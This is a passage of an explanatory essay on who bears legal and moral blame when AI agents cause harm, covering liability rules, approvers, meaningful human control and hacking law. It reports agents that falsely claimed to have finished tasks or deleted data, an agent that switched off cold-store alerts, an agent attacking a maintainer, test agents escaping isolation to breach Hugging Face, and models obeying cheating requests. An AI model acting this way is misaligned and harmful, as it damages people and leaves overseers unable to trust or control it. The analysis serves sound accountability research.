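The law varies widely by jurisdiction. In England, each party liable for the same damage is generally liable for all of it, and the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978 lets it recover from the others whatever a court finds just. California keeps joint liability for economic losses such as spoiled stock, but not for pain and suffering. In Texas, a defendant is normally liable for the whole only if its share of responsibility exceeds 50%. Nobody in the example reaches that figure, so the customer would get $800,000 unless it could recover the rest under the storage contract.

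The disagreement between these rules closely matches the one between the two calculations. Joint and several liability makes sense if a party who could have prevented the entire loss is responsible for all of it, as Chockler and Halpern's score implies, while liability by share makes sense if the loss is a single total to be divided, as in Shapley's method. Critics of the joint rule complain that victims will pursue whoever has the most money, and it does seem harsh that a party with 5% of the fault could have to pay everything and then try to recover the rest from the others. Thompson (2004), in *The Problem of Many Hands*, notes that on his criteria one person can be more responsible than another without owing a matching share of the compensation. On that view, a court can at least make the developer pay more than $300,000 without calling it more blameworthy.

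With AI agents, the stronger reason for the joint rule is that integrators are often small companies. If each party owes only its share, a large company can give the riskiest work to a firm with no assets, and the victim will bear the cost when that firm fails. Under the joint rule, the developer and the operator have a reason to check whether the integrator can pay before they do business with it. Dividing any shortfall among the remaining parties in proportion to their shares still gives them that reason, but spares the reviewer a $1 million bill.

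### Proving who did what

All these percentages depend on evidence. In the medicine case, a complete interaction log would contain the tool call that turned off the alerts, its time, any approval, and the summary sent to the reviewer. It would not show why the integrator had allowed such a call or what the developer had seen in its tests. That evidence is in emails, complaints and test reports, which the customer's lawyers would have to get from companies reluctant to hand them over.

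An agent's reports about its own work also need checking. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to provoke failures in agents that had email accounts, lasting memory and control of their own virtual machines. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when the state of the system showed that it had not. Some agents reported deleting confidential information that was still accessible. A court should therefore compare the agent's messages with records that the agent could not write to, such as those of the cold store's controller.

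Investigators with thousands of steps to read will want software to find the one that caused the failure. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), Shaokun Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark, Who&When, from the failure logs of 127 multi-agent systems. Human annotators marked the agent at fault and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed. The best automated methods identified the right agent 53.5% of the time but the right step only 14.2% of the time.

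Later that year, *Abduct, Act, Predict* (2025) described a method that did much better by copying how a human investigator might think. A language model infers what caused the failure, proposes a correction to one step, and predicts whether the task would then have succeeded. The method found the right step in about 47% of the benchmark's computer-generated cases and 29% of its hand-built ones. Models have improved considerably since then, so current tools can probably do better. But the decisive step is only a but-for cause. In the medicine case, that step is easy to find because the alerts went off on day 61. The difficult part is working back from it to the people who made it possible.

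It can even be hard to know which people to look for. Blycha and colleagues point out that the standard protocols agents use to communicate can show that an agent had technical permission to act, but not who is legally responsible for the agent. They propose a register that ties every agent to an identified person or company. This would help with businesses that want to be trusted, but an operator who wants to stay anonymous, as MJ Rathbun's did, would presumably not register.

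Mukherjee and Chang propose organising the evidence, once investigators have it, in an Operational Agency Graph, which maps the people, companies and AI systems involved and the causal connections between them. For each AI system, the court would use how it pursued its goal as a proxy for intent, what it could predict as a proxy for foresight, and its safety features as a proxy for a standard of care. The purpose is to identify the human choices that shaped the system, without treating the AI as a legal person, and then to divide culpability among developers, companies that adapted the model, operators and users.

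In the medicine case, the graph would link the manager's request to the agent, the agent to the alerts, and the alerts to the spoiled stock. The missing approval step would point to the integrator. If the model could easily have predicted that warm medicines spoil, someone could have built the agent to warn of the danger before acting, and the court would ask why nobody did. The stand-in for intent is more doubtful, because an agent may pursue savings single-mindedly due to the manager's wording, the integrator's standing instructions or the developer's training, and its behaviour looks the same in each case.

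The graph is also only as reliable as the records behind it. For the attack on Shambaugh, it would have to include a personality file that both the operator and the agent could edit. Unless someone kept earlier versions of the file, the court could not tell whether the operator or the agent had written the line about not standing down.

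## Is a person who only set the goal or clicked approve responsible?

Sometimes it is clear from the logs that one person typed a sentence, another clicked a button, and the agent did everything in between. In the medicine case, these people are the manager who asked for lower storage costs and the reviewer who let the daily summaries pass. Their employer may have to pay whether or not they are at fault, so the question here is mostly about blame.

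### Control and knowledge

Aristotle held in the *Nicomachean Ethics* that we blame people for what they do voluntarily, and that force or ignorance can make an act involuntary. Philosophers still argue about the details, but most accept that a person is to blame only if they had enough control over what happened and knew, or were in a position to know, what they were doing. Thompson's test for officials is a version of these two conditions.

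Someone who sets a goal has a lot of control at the start. The manager could have forbidden changes to safety equipment, or asked for savings only on cleaning and rent, and could have stopped the run on any of the next sixty days. But the manager didn't know about the step that mattered. People who delegate to an agent typically have the most control when they know least about what it will do, and they find out about a step only after the agent has taken it.

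Unlike someone who only set the goal, an approver may see the specific step the agent proposes, but can only approve or refuse it. The power to refuse gives them little control if they don't understand the request, have only a few seconds to decide, or would be penalized for refusing, as would happen if the distributor marked its reviewer down for every saving the reviewer blocked.

Both conditions come in degrees, and so does blame. The manager knew that the building held medicines and that the agent would be looking for things to cut. The manager could therefore have expected some sort of trouble, though not this trouble in particular, and was somewhat careless. Heyneman had less reason to worry, because asking for help getting into a conference doesn't usually leave a person owing 24,000 francs. But he presumably knew that he had given the agent the means to write to strangers in his name.

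### What an approver can realistically check

The Hugging Face breach gives some idea of how much work it would take to approve an agent's actions one by one. At one action every 22 seconds, an approver would have had to work for four and a half days without sleep to keep up. If checking each action took a minute, the 17,600 actions would fill about 37 eight-hour working days. Hugging Face initially described more than 17,000 events "over a weekend", or roughly one every ten seconds, but later corrected the duration, according to *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

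Even when grouped, as in the reconstruction that Schneier reprints, the actions form about 6,280 clusters, or one a minute, day and night. Most of what the approver saw would also have been useless. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed and led nowhere, and that the agent ran every destructive command it sent to a cloud service only as a simulation. Someone judging these steps one at a time would have seen a long series of dead ends and some apparent caution.

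The danger came from the sequence of steps the agent took. In *The real danger in OpenAI's Hugging Face hack* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), the Harvard researcher Stephen Casper criticises OpenAI, which had announced that it had added monitoring that looks at an agent's whole run instead of judging each step in isolation. Casper was surprised that the company didn't already have this. Such monitoring is a job for software. Hugging Face used AI agents to read the attack log, and they did in hours what would usually have taken days.

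These figures come from a swarm of agents attacking computers at full speed, and an agent that tidies a warehouse budget does far less. The distributor's reviewer can't blame volume, because a daily summary is short enough to read, but after two months of harmless summaries people learn that reading them is a waste of time. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. A company that relies on someone to stay alert for 61 days is relying on something psychologists have known for decades to be unlikely.

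An approval is weak evidence of responsibility until we know what the approver saw. A log of how long each request stayed on the screen can help establish that. A reviewer who approved forty requests in two minutes did not examine them. That counts against the reviewer, but also against whoever received the approval times every week and did not change the review process.

### The moral crumple zone

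Companies and newspapers often blame the person at the controls anyway. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) names this pattern after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Similarly, a person with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame when it fails, which protects the reputation of the system and its builders. Elish thinks this can happen by accident or on purpose.

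One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A relief valve jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and shut off the emergency pumps, which made things much worse. But the control room had no direct indicator of the water level, so they had to infer it from another tank, which stayed full. Managers had also put up with clogged filters for weeks rather than shut the reactor down. Within two weeks of the accident, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* attributed it primarily to human error. An Associated Press story two months later mentioned the control room's design only at the end.

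Elish doesn't deny that the operators made mistakes, but she objects that people looked only at the last mistakes in a long series, because those could be tied to a particular person. This makes the idea harder to apply than it first appears, since we can't say that someone was *wrongly* blamed without knowing how much blame they deserved.

Elish's opening example illustrates the difficulty. In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was walking her bicycle across a road in Arizona. A safety driver sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. After Elish wrote, prosecutors announced that they had found no basis for charging Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years' probation. That looks like a crumple zone, but federal investigators found that the driver had been watching a video on a phone and could probably have avoided the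 crash by paying attention. They also found that Uber had poor safety procedures, supervised its drivers badly, and had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The driver deserved some blame, but it still seems wrong that nobody else faced a criminal charge.

The reviewer in the medicine case could easily end up in the same position. The distributor can fire the reviewer, tell the customer that it has dealt with the problem, and leave the agent's access to the alerts unchanged. If that day's summary mentioned the alerts, the reviewer failed to do the one thing the job required. Even so, the reviewer was the last of several people who could have prevented the loss, and had the least say in how the agent worked.

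### Meaningful human control

If having a human press a button isn't enough, we need to say what would be. Campaigners against autonomous weapons began calling for "meaningful human control" in the early 2010s, mostly without defining it. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined it by two conditions in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018).

The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. The manager wanted lower costs but also wanted the medicines to stay usable, and would have said so if asked. The agent responded only to the wish for lower costs, so it failed this condition even though it did what it had been told.

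The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it might have. The same person must also recognise that others could rightly hold them responsible for those effects. The distributor's reviewer might well accept being answerable but have no idea that the agent could reach the alerts. An engineer at the integrator might know exactly what the agent could reach but never have thought of its mistakes as an engineer's problem. In that case, nobody meets both requirements.

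This account is attractive because it doesn't require anyone to be watching. An agent could run for a week without a single approval and still be under meaningful control if it reliably avoided doing what its users would object to and someone who understood it had taken responsibility for running it. An agent that asks for approval every minute could fail both conditions, so companies that add an approval button to satisfy a regulator may not be bringing their agents under meaningful control.

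The tracking condition is hard to apply when people's reasons conflict. Shambaugh had good reasons for wanting to be left alone, while the operator of MJ Rathbun wanted an agent with strong opinions, and the definition doesn't by itself settle whose reasons the agent should have followed. The condition is also a standard for building and running systems more than a rule for blaming people after one fails. If nobody understood the distributor's agent well enough to answer for it, the natural conclusion is that somebody made a mistake earlier, by switching it on.

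### Choosing not to look

We blame a drunk driver for a crash even if they had no real control of the car at that moment, because they chose to drink and then drive. We can also blame people for harm they cause through ignorance if they earlier failed to learn something they should have. In *Culpable Ignorance* (1983), the philosopher Holly Smith imagined a doctor who gives a premature baby too much oxygen and damages its eyes. The doctor didn't know about the danger, but should have read a recent medical journal that explained it.

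On this reasoning, goal-setters can't excuse themselves by pointing out that they never saw the harmful step, if not seeing it was their own choice. The clearest example is MJ Rathbun's operator, who turned down the knowledge by telling the agent not to ask about comments on its code. It is hard to feel much sympathy for someone in that position who says they didn't know, even if they never wanted anybody attacked. (Criminal lawyers have their own terms for this, such as recklessness and wilful blindness.)

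But if not looking is always culpable, then so is using a long-horizon agent at all, because people use these agents so they don't have to watch the work. We don't usually judge people this way when they delegate to other people. A householder who leaves a plumber alone for the afternoon has done nothing wrong, and may even be sensible to keep out of the way.

Manuel Vargas raised a related objection in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005). To blame people for an outcome because of an earlier choice, we have to show that they could reasonably have foreseen that kind of outcome when they made the choice. Every adult knows that drinking impairs driving, but few warehouse managers would have foreseen that a request like this one could lead to a warm cold store. Porter's view, which bases responsibility on the decision to hand the task over, faces the same difficulty.

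Responsibility then depends on whether the person had a particular reason to check on the agent, or an easy way to make checking unnecessary. MJ Rathbun's operator had such a reason once the complaints arrived, but left the agent running. Heyneman probably had no particular reason to stay awake, but if the agent's settings included a spending limit, he could have set one quickly. Careful people also set such limits when they delegate to humans. A new employee gets a company card with a low limit, so nobody needs to check the statements every hour.

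It is also unclear how much blame a person deserves for the earlier choice. Suppose a thousand managers give an agent the same careless instruction and only one of them loses any stock. If we judge them only on their choices, the unlucky manager deserves no more blame than the rest, which seems very little for $1 million of spoiled medicine. But judging them on results means blaming one manager for bad luck. Philosophers haven't settled this question. Civil courts largely avoid it because they compensate people who have suffered harm, and the other 999 managers harmed nobody.

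### The person in the driver's seat and the lawyer who signed

British and American law already contain two very different answers for a human who lets a machine do the work.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 covers cars that can drive themselves for all or part of a journey. While an authorised self-driving feature is in control, the person in the driver's seat, called the user-in-charge, generally commits no offence if the car speeds or runs a red light. A company that the government has authorised, usually the manufacturer or the software developer, answers to the regulator for how the car drives. The user-in-charge must still be fit to drive and must insure the car. If the car signals them to take over, they have a set period to do so, after which they lose this legal protection. In 2025, ministers were aiming to have the whole scheme in force in the second half of 2027.

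The protection makes sense because the Act counts a feature as self-driving only if the car can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in case they need to step in. The Law Commissions, whose report led to the Act, concluded that people are bad at monitoring a machine when they rarely have to step in, and that prosecuting them for failing to do so would be unfair. The Act also makes it an offence to market a car as self-driving if the government hasn't authorised it, so a manufacturer can't tell buyers they may relax and later blame them in court for not watching.

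In *Mata v. Avianca*, a US court penalised a lawyer who had only signed a colleague's AI-assisted brief. Steven Schwartz had researched the brief with ChatGPT, which invented several court decisions. Schwartz was not admitted to practise in that federal court, so Peter LoDuca, a colleague at his firm, signed the brief, but he did not read any of the cases in it. LoDuca was in effect the human approver. Judge Kevin Castel saw nothing wrong with lawyers using a reliable AI tool, but American court rules make whoever signs a filing responsible for making reasonable inquiries first. He fined the two lawyers and their firm a total of $5,000.

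The fine was only partly a penalty for failing to check, though people often cite the case that way. The judge had to find bad faith before he could impose a fine, and he found it largely in what Schwartz and LoDuca did afterwards. When Avianca's lawyers said they could not find the cases, the two stood by the citations and submitted what purported to be the text of the decisions, also from ChatGPT. The judge indicated he would have seen things differently if they had owned up promptly.

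The two answers can be reconciled because the circumstances differ. Under the Act, the government has examined the machine, another party has agreed to take responsibility for it, and the human gets a clear signal when their duty resumes. None of this was true in *Mata*, and a lawyer can look up a case in a couple of minutes.

No government has examined the distributor's agent in this way, and nobody has told the reviewer they can stop checking, so the reviewer is closer to LoDuca. The comparison fits someone who reviews a daily summary, but it fits poorly when an approver faces thousands of actions, because they could not have done LoDuca's job however diligent they were. Lawmakers could adapt the British approach by letting a company promise that its agent is safe to leave alone at a particular job, and holding the company responsible for the agent if it isn't. Few companies would make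 that promise today. But if a company's advertising tells people to hand over the work and get on with their lives, a court could reasonably give less weight to a small-print clause telling them to supervise the agent continuously.

### Whom people blame

In *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, Carro and Lagnado (2026) tested how ordinary people assign blame in cases like these. British and American participants read short stories in which an AI system hacks hundreds of bank accounts, costing a bank and its clients millions of dollars. In the first study, a user tells the AI to "generate money quickly", and the AI decides by itself to hack the bank. Fifty participants rated separately, from 0 to 100, how much the AI and the user each caused the loss. They gave the AI 80.4 and the user 42.2.

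Later studies changed what Brown did and who else was involved, with roughly 50 to 80 people reading each version:

| What happened in the story | Cause: Brown | Cause: AI | Blame: Brown | Blame: AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brown asks for money quickly | 42.2 | 80.4 | 45 | 78.4 |
| Brown tells the AI to hack the bank | 82 | 62.2 | 86.7 | 47.4 |
| Brown asks for money quickly and says it is for a political campaign | 50.9 | 79.5 | 49.7 | 73.7 |
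| Brown only mentions wanting to fund a campaign, and the AI sets its own goal | 48 | 78.1 | 49.4 | 73.2 |
| Brown asks for money quickly and goes shopping; the developer skipped safety tests | 38.1 | 73.3 | 36.4 | 68.5 |

Choosing the means made a large difference, as one would expect, but choosing the goal surprisingly made almost none. Participants scored Brown about the same whether he had asked for money or had only talked about his plans. People may see a vague request as hardly more than a remark, or participants may have been unsure and chosen scores near the middle of the scale. We can't tell which from the averages.

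Carro and Lagnado also swapped the roles, so that an AI told Brown to make money quickly and Brown decided to hack the bank. Participants gave Brown 92.7 for causing the loss and the AI 27.4. In the original roles, the AI had scored 79.5 for the same decision and the human had scored 50.9 for the same vague instruction. People seem to expect more of humans in either role. But the swap changed both who gave the instruction and who received it, so the AI's low score may reflect a belief that machines bear less responsibility for setting goals, or the old intuition that a free human choice breaks the causal chain. A version with two humans would have helped to separate these explanations.

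In the version with the developer, participants gave the developer 81.8 for cause and 82.2 for blame, the highest scores in that story. They blamed Brown only lightly, although he had left the AI unsupervised while he bought groceries and the developer said users should watch it continuously. This doesn't look like a moral crumple zone. But participants had read explicitly that the developer failed to test properly and that experts thought testing could have caught the problem. The public learned about the control room at Three Mile Island much more slowly. People may judge the nearest human fairly when they are given all the facts, but unfairly when the first headlines name only the operator.

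Carro and Lagnado conclude that introducing the developer reduced the scores for the user, Brown, from 50.9 to 38.1 for cause. But the story with the higher score also included Brown's political campaign, and the story with the developer did not. Compared with the first study, which also left out the campaign, the drop is only from 42.2 to 38.1. Their last study gives a firmer result. It changed the first story only by describing the AI as two parts, a language model that planned the hack and a tool that carried it out. Brown's actions were the same, but his score for cause fell to 25 when the story named more possible causes.

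A lawyer defending a goal-setter could use this by describing the agent as a planner, a memory, a browser and five sub-agents, while a lawyer suing the goal-setter could call it "the AI". Judges often leave causation to common sense, so findings like these may help predict what jurors will do, but they are less useful for deciding what jurors *ought* to do. If a lawyer's description of the software can move a person's share of the responsibility by 17 points, that is a reason to give jurors clearer instructions, not to write the effect into law.

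The researchers also present their results as evidence against a responsibility gap, because participants still held humans responsible for what an autonomous AI had done. But Matthias worried that such blame might be unfair, and a survey can't settle whether it is. The same participants gave the AI more than 70 out of 100 for blame in most of the stories where it chose to hack the bank, which is of little use to a court. They also came from only two countries, both rich and English-speaking, and all read about the same crime, so we don't know how they would judge a different case, such as a cold store that got too warm.

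### Vague goals and cheating

Opinions about Henry Brown also don't show how people behave when they give the instructions themselves. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) tested this with dice. Participants saw ten rolls and earned a cent for each point reported, so they could make a little more by lying. In the first study, 597 people either reported the rolls themselves or had a simple program report for them. Of those who used the program, some wrote exact rules for it, such as what to report when the die showed a 2, some picked a set of example reports for it to learn from, and some set a seven-step dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit".

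More people asked for a lie when they had to spell it out less precisely. About 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest, compared with about 75% of those who wrote rules, 50% of those who chose examples, and 15% of those who set the dial. The percentages were nearly the same in a second study of 801 people who could choose whether to delegate.

The 15% figure calls for caution because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, and a person who moved it one step towards profit counted as a partial cheat. The pattern held when the researchers measured the amount of over-reporting instead, and when they changed the dial's labels. A more serious limitation here is that people don't usually instruct agents with a dial. When 390 other participants wrote instructions in plain language, about a quarter asked for some cheating, much the same as with exact rules. They asked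 human helpers to cheat about as often as they asked machines. So plain language alone doesn't seem to have the dial's effect. The effect may depend on whether a person can get the dishonest result without describing it. "Cut storage costs" allows that in a way that an instruction about a die roll does not, but nobody has shown that managers take advantage of it.

The helpers differed more than the people instructing them. Across the dice task and a second task about tax evasion, paid human helpers carried out only about 25% to 40% of the requests for full cheating. The AI models carried out about 95% in the dice task and 60% in the tax task. Those models included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now very old, and current models might well refuse more often. Still, an employer with a dubious request has always had to find an employee willing to carry it out, which has probably prevented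 a fair amount of harm.

The dice experiment can show what a liability rule might encourage, but with a maximum prize of 60 cents, it can't settle who should pay for $1 million of medicine. If people are liable for the steps they specify but not for the steps they leave open, careful users have a reason to give vague instructions, and the experiment suggests that some will take advantage of that freedom. Köbis and colleagues recommend avoiding interfaces that make it easy for people to claim they didn't know how a machine would interpret their instructions. A court can also discourage vagueness by asking what limits the person could have stated but didn't.

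That question is fair only if stating a limit helps. In the dice task, three of the four models still mostly cheated on request after a general reminder about fairness and integrity. Reminders placed in the user's instructions worked better in the tax task. A flat prohibition of the specific act, placed at the end of the user's instructions, worked best in both tasks. The manager could have written such a prohibition about the stock in one line, without knowing anything about temperature alerts.

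## Can anyone be guilty of a crime that no human intended?

A manager who forgets to put a limit on a warehouse agent may deserve some blame, but hardly anyone would call that a crime. A break-in at another company's servers looks more like one. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing in September 2026 that replacing "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee" in the reports on the Hugging Face breach would make them read like an indictment with the defendant's confession attached (Johnson, 2026, *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*). Yet nobody had brought criminal charges by 13 October (Mills, 2026, *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*), and California's November lawsuit against OpenAI is a civil case.

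The main obstacle to convicting anyone is that a serious crime normally requires a guilty mind (*mens rea*) as well as a prohibited act. When an agent breaks into a computer by steps that no human chose, there may be nobody with the required state of mind.

### Four states of mind

American lawyers usually rank guilty states of mind using the Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state legislatures.

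| State of mind | What it means | How it could arise in the medicine case |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose, or intention | The person wants the result | The manager tells the agent to ruin a customer's stock |
| Knowledge | The person is practically certain of the result | The manager wants only savings, but knows that the stock cannot survive the agent's plan |
| Recklessness | The person is aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk and takes it anyway | An engineer at the integrator knows that the agent turns off safety equipment, and releases it to cold stores unchanged |
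| Criminal negligence | The person is unaware of such a risk but should have noticed it, and falls far below reasonable care | The engineer never opens the complaints |

English law has similar categories, though it seldom punishes negligence outside offences such as manslaughter. Recklessness differs from negligence in requiring awareness of the risk, which is hard to prove when one team at a company sees the alerts and another restarts the tests. Prosecutors must also prove it beyond reasonable doubt, whereas a civil claimant need only show that it is more likely than not.

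A legal analysis on Mondaq describes a struggling hospital that uses an agent to bill the government. The hospital tells the agent to maximise receipts and obey the law, but after some months the agent starts assigning false codes that raise the payments. A person who did this could get ten years in prison. However, American law only counts it as healthcare fraud if someone acts "knowingly and willfully". The hospital's staff were at worst negligent, so they have not committed the crime, although the government has lost as much money as if they had.

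### What American hacking law requires

The main federal hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, or CFAA. These are its most relevant offences:

| Part of section 1030 | What the defendant must do | State of mind about the damage |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2) | *Intentionally* access a computer without permission and obtain information | No damage needed |
| (a)(4) | *Knowingly* access a computer without permission, intending to defraud, and obtain something of value | No damage needed |
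| (a)(5)(A) | *Knowingly* send a program, code or command that causes damage | Intention |
| (a)(5)(B) | *Intentionally* access a computer without permission and cause damage | Recklessness |
| (a)(5)(C) | *Intentionally* access a computer without permission and cause damage and loss | None |

If a human had copied private code and datasets from Hugging Face, as the agents did, the obvious charge would be under subsection (a)(2) of the CFAA. But that subsection requires intentional access, and nobody at OpenAI meant to get into Hugging Face's computers. Department of Justice policy also requires prosecutors to be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. Leonard Bailey, who used to lead the department's cybersecurity unit, told Johnson that he would not consider a CFAA charge under the present law.

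Part (a)(5)(B) seems more promising because it requires only recklessness about the damage, but the access must still be intentional. It is like a law that covers a burglar who breaks in on purpose and carelessly smashes a vase, but not someone whose badly trained dog gets into a neighbour's house. Part (a)(5)(C) requires no guilty state of mind about the damage, but it too requires intentional access. The defence could also dispute whether there was any damage. The CFAA defines damage as harm to the integrity or availability of data or systems, so copying a file may not count, though a prosecutor could point to the machines that Hugging Face had to rebuild.

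English law has much the same gap. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, the defendant must intend to gain access and know that it is unauthorised. Section 3 also covers people who are reckless about impairing a computer, but they must still know that their act is unauthorised.

### The Morris worm

The nearest precedent is *United States v. Morris* (1991). In November 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to the next, to demonstrate how poor security was on the early internet. To avoid crowding a machine, the worm checked whether it already had a copy. Morris expected programmers to defend their machines by making them falsely report one, so he made the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time a machine reported a copy. He badly underestimated how often machines would be checked. Computers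 crashed at universities, military sites and medical research centres, and his attempt to send out instructions for stopping the worm came too late.

On appeal, Morris argued that the government should have had to prove that he intended the damage. The court held that the word "intentionally" in the law at the time applied to the access, not the damage, and upheld his conviction. His sentence was three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

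*AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) treats the Morris case as guidance on AI agents because the worm did its damage without further direction from its author. The comparison works for the damage but not for the unauthorized access. Morris wrote the worm to enter computers he had no right to use, so he intended the break-ins, though not the crashes. OpenAI's staff wanted the agents to attack test machines and had set up the isolated environment to keep them away from other people's computers.

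The other case that Cohen and colleagues cite, *Bowen v. Porsche Cars* (2021), has the same difficulty. Porsche's remote software update allegedly damaged its customers' cars, and the court let the claim go ahead, but Porsche had at least meant to send the update to those cars.

When a gunman aims at one person and kills another, courts transfer his intention to the person he killed. A prosecutor might try to transfer OpenAI's intention from the test machines to Hugging Face in the same way, but the gunman's intention was guilty from the start, whereas a company may lawfully arrange an attack on its own computers. *Morris* would be a much better precedent against someone who told an agent to get into as many strangers' computers as possible but didn't expect any of them to crash.

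### Whose permission does an agent need?

Sometimes a company does intend its agent to enter a computer system, and the dispute is over whether it had permission. Perplexity, an AI search company, makes a browser called Comet with an agent that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and shop there. In *Amazon v. Perplexity*, Amazon complains that the agent kept accessing accounts after Amazon expressly withdrew permission and tried to block it. Perplexity replies that the account holders had asked the agent to do this, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Raising New Questions of Fraud and Privacy Liability* (2026).

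An earlier decision helps Amazon. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), a company used customers' logins to collect their Facebook data, and kept doing so after Facebook told it to stop and blocked its internet addresses. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, found the company liable. The judges compared the company to someone who borrows a friend's key to a safe deposit box and carries a shotgun into the bank. The bank can ban that person even if the friend has given permission.

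The trial court found that Amazon was likely to succeed on some of its claims and ordered Perplexity to stop. The Ninth Circuit suspended that order during the appeal, which was still pending when Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) came out on 30 July. On 5 August, Techdirt's *Ninth Circuit* (2026) reported a ruling, apparently in this case, under the headline "Your AI Agent Can't Violate Hacking Law. But You Might."

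The law firm Alston & Bird points out that the trial court focused on access after Amazon had withdrawn permission, and did not ask whether a human had directed each visit. That approach makes sense for a shopping agent, because its maker knows where it goes and can decide to keep sending it there. It is less helpful for the Hugging Face breach, where OpenAI also had no permission but nobody at the company had decided to send agents to Hugging Face.

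### Is it reckless to switch the safeguards off?

Cohen and colleagues argue that prosecutors still have a plausible theory of liability under (a)(5)(B). OpenAI gave highly capable models the task of exploiting software, deliberately reduced their safeguards, and left them one restricted link to outside networks. Cohen and colleagues say these choices could amount to reckless disregard of a known risk.

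The dates support them on recklessness, because OpenAI's staff had seen several warning signs before resuming the tests on 7 July. But the staff had also closed the weaknesses they knew of. If they honestly thought this had dealt with the danger, they were at most negligent, even if their judgement was poor. A jury could reasonably decide either way. Proving recklessness would still not be enough, because the clause also requires intentional access, so the argument is more convincing as a reason to change the law than as an interpretation of it.

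Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, thinks that the first company whose agents broke out could say it didn't know they were capable of it, but that no company can say this after the second, third or fourth incident. This argument is persuasive about recklessness but weaker as proof of knowledge, because knowing that agents sometimes break in is different from knowing that these agents will.

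Anthropic's review found three incidents in 141,006 test runs, or about one in 47,000. A company that repeated the same number of runs under the same conditions would have roughly a 95% chance of at least one more break-in, although each run would almost certainly be harmless. Kenneth Simons's *Statistical Knowledge Deconstructed* (2012) discusses the kind of question this raises, which is whether the company knows that it will break into someone's computer. A builder who puts up enough tall buildings can be practically certain that a worker will die, but people don't generally think the builder has knowingly killed anyone. Courts generally look for knowledge about a particular act, and they would probably do the same with agents. The builder's position would be much worse if the scaffolding had already collapsed twice and the builder had put it up again in the same way.

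Prosecutors can sometimes prove wilful blindness instead of knowledge. Under the US Supreme Court's test in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), the defendant must believe that a fact is highly probable and take deliberate steps to avoid learning it. MJ Rathbun's operator took such a step by telling the agent not to ask questions, but may never have thought an attack on a maintainer likely. OpenAI's staff investigated the June alert and misjudged it, which is different from deliberately avoiding the facts.

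Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to weaken a safeguard, because a documented risk analysis can be a defence to recklessness. The same record can also be the best evidence for the prosecution, since a memo that describes a risk proves that somebody was aware of it. A company would still be foolish not to write one, but to look careful it also has to take serious precautions, because doing nothing about a documented risk looks terrible.

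In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Attorney General to prioritize CFAA cases against people who use AI to break into computers. Alston & Bird notes that the order does not widen the Act. It may lead to more prosecutions of people who tell agents to hack, but it doesn't help prosecutors when no human intended the break-in.

### Innocent agents and guilty companies

A person can commit a crime through an "innocent agent", someone who doesn't know what they are doing. In *R v Michael* (1840), a mother who wanted her baby dead gave its nurse a bottle of laudanum, an opium mixture, and said it was medicine. The nurse put the bottle on the mantelpiece, and the nurse's five-year-old son later gave the baby some of it. The baby died. The mother was guilty of murder, even though she had not planned for the poison to reach her child that way.

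The same reasoning fits anyone who orders an AI agent to hack, and it would make little difference that the agent chose its own method. American federal law has a similar rule for a person who "willfully causes" another to commit the prohibited act. But both rules combine an innocent party's act with a guilty person's intent, so neither applies when no human intended the break-in.

Companies can also be guilty of crimes. In American federal law, a company is generally guilty if an employee commits a crime in the course of the job and at least partly for the company's benefit. In England, prosecutors have traditionally had to prove that someone senior enough to count as the company's directing mind had a guilty mind, though a 2023 Act made it easier to convict companies of economic crimes that their senior managers commit. In both countries, the prosecution usually has to show that a human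 was guilty, and an AI agent is not an employee.

Prosecutors might instead add together what different employees knew. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the bank had failed to report a customer's large cash withdrawals. The trial judge told the jury that the bank's knowledge was the sum of what its employees knew, and the appeals court approved. This approach could help prosecutors when each team at a developer has seen only one warning sign. But adding up knowledge does not establish intent. In a later case against Philip Morris, cited in the Mondaq analysis, an appeals court required wrongful intent in specific employees.

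### Crimes that need no guilty mind

Gabriel Weil, who teaches law in Houston, fears that an agent could do something that would be a crime if a person did it, and that existing law might hold nobody liable (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*). That could happen in a hacking prosecution, but his warning applies less to civil law, where a victim can sue for carelessness without proving that anybody intended the break-in.

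Section 1030(g) of the CFAA allows civil suits, but Hugging Face would find it hard to use. It could sue only someone who has violated the Act, so it would still have to prove intentional access. The section also bars claims for the negligent design of software. LaCasse's *US Senate subcommittee tackles rogue AI risks, accountability* reports that Ohm suggested Congress let people sue developers and deployers under the Act when an agent carries out a cyberattack.

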